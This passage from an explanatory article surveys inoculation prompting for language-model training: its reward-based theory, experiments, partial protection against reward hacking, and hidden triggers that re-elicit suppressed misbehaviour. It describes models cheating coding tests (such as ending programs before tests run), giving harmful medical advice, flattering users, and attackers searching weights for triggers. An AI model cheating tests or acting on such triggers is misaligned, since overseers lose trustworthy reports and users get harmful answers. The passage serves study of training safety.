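Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, a Spanish answer leaves little for training to correct, much as lookups in a Limited Memory Language Model left little need to memorise facts.

In one experiment that supports this, they first taught Qwen 2.5 7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though it doesn't mention the language. The name Alice, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.

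Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the idea into a formula for training with rewards. In theory, the best possible trained model is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp[r(x, y) / β]

where r is the reward for the answer and β controls how far training may move from the original model. The reward usually combines several traits. If raters happen to prefer cheerful answers, part of r rewards cheerfulness, even if nobody intended that. A prompt that asks for cheerfulness raises the probability of cheerful answers before any training. If it raises that probability by as much as the reward would, training has nothing left to add, and the prompt has explained the trait away.

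Suppose that before training, the shop's assistant promises a forbidden refund in 12% of difficult cases (log-odds of −2), while staff in the old chats do so in 50% (log-odds of 0). Ordinary training then has to raise the log-odds by 2. If the inoculation prompt alone raises the assistant's rate to 38% (log-odds of −0.5), training with the prompt has to add only 0.5. If that increase carries over when the prompt is removed, the log-odds go from −2 to −1.5, and the assistant makes such promises in 18% of cases instead of 50%.

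Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting 5% of its training data to show traits such as overconfidence, formality or a habit of mentioning goblins. Inoculation prompts during preference training substantially reduced these traits, as did subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Under the formula, these are two ways of doing the same thing.

If this account is right, the prompts that bring out a behaviour most strongly before training should also inoculate best. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four of the five cases they checked, ranging from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet inoculation still worked. The prompts may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the tests.

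Alternatively, the model may simply learn to tie the behaviour to a fixed piece of text. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that drawing prompts from a smaller set protects better than drawing them from a larger one, which fits this explanation. But unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests, so the prompt's meaning also matters. Both effects probably contribute.

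### Partial protection in reinforcement learning

The 2025 experiments used fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that asks for cheating also produces more cheating for the reward to reinforce. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* lists known tricks, such as ending a program before the tests can run, and asks the model to use them because this helps developers find weak spots.

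Results have been mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the system prompt in the test, and the rates varied widely between runs. Without any protection, the rate reached 49.8% under the prompt used in training. The difference between the two studies may come from the tasks or the prompts, but neither study isolates the cause.

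Anthropic has nonetheless used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, as Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

### Triggers left in the weights

An inoculated model has still trained on the bad examples, and some prompts can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation often stops misalignment from appearing on standard tests, but that prompts similar to the inoculation prompt can still trigger it, as can harmless prompts and even ones that mean the opposite. The triggered behaviour was often less frequent than without inoculation, so the method still helped.

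*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts that bring back more of the behaviour put the model in a hidden state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Comparing the prompts' wording is a poor way to predict which ones are dangerous. A developer who has the weights could compare hidden states to search for triggers before release.

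Some remedies try to make the triggers narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in good examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that say the opposite of the inoculation prompt, so the model also sees good behaviour under text that resembles the trigger. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a LoRA adapter that developers attach during training and then remove, which leaves no trigger text for users to type. Its tests also showed that prompts can fail because models often refused to give bad medical advice when asked, so the prompt did little to explain the bad advice in the training data. The prompt "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

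Africa and Holmes made the whole inoculation prompt a single new token that no keyboard can produce. They trained its embedding on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers, then deleted the embedding before release. They compared this with the older method of mixing in good examples, on models of 27 to 32 billion weights trained on harmful advice. When a user typed the English inoculation prompt, models trained with the older method gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time, compared with at most 8% for models trained with the new token.

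This hides the behaviour without deleting it. When the researchers put the token back, the bad advice returned. An attacker with the weights could also search automatically for text that had a similar effect. This search succeeded on Gemma, partly succeeded on OLMo and failed on Qwen. The method did not stop the models from flattering users about wrong answers, because they had absorbed some of that behaviour as a default and needed no trigger to show it.

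### Choosing what to move

The shop would do better to distil a stable part of the prompt, such as several pages on tone, than the refund rule. It would save the cost of sending those pages, but it would have to keep the text and the original weights, because changing the tone later would mean editing the text and distilling it into the original model again. Fifty steps of 128 answers is a small training run, but the tests afterwards take as long as for any new model. The tests should include conversations in which the old text appears in the context.

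If staff can find the forbidden promises in the old chats, deleting those chats is safer than inoculation, because the model never learns to make such promises from them. Inoculation is more useful when nearly all the data has the fault, and it works only for a fault that staff can describe in advance. After inoculating, staff should test the assistant with system prompts that mention refunds or promises, including the one they plan to use. A line such as "Never promise refunds that the policy forbids" might trigger the forbidden promises because it resembles the inoculation prompt.

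A shop that rents its model usually can't find out which inoculation prompts the developer used, so it can't tell in advance whether its own system prompt resembles one of them.
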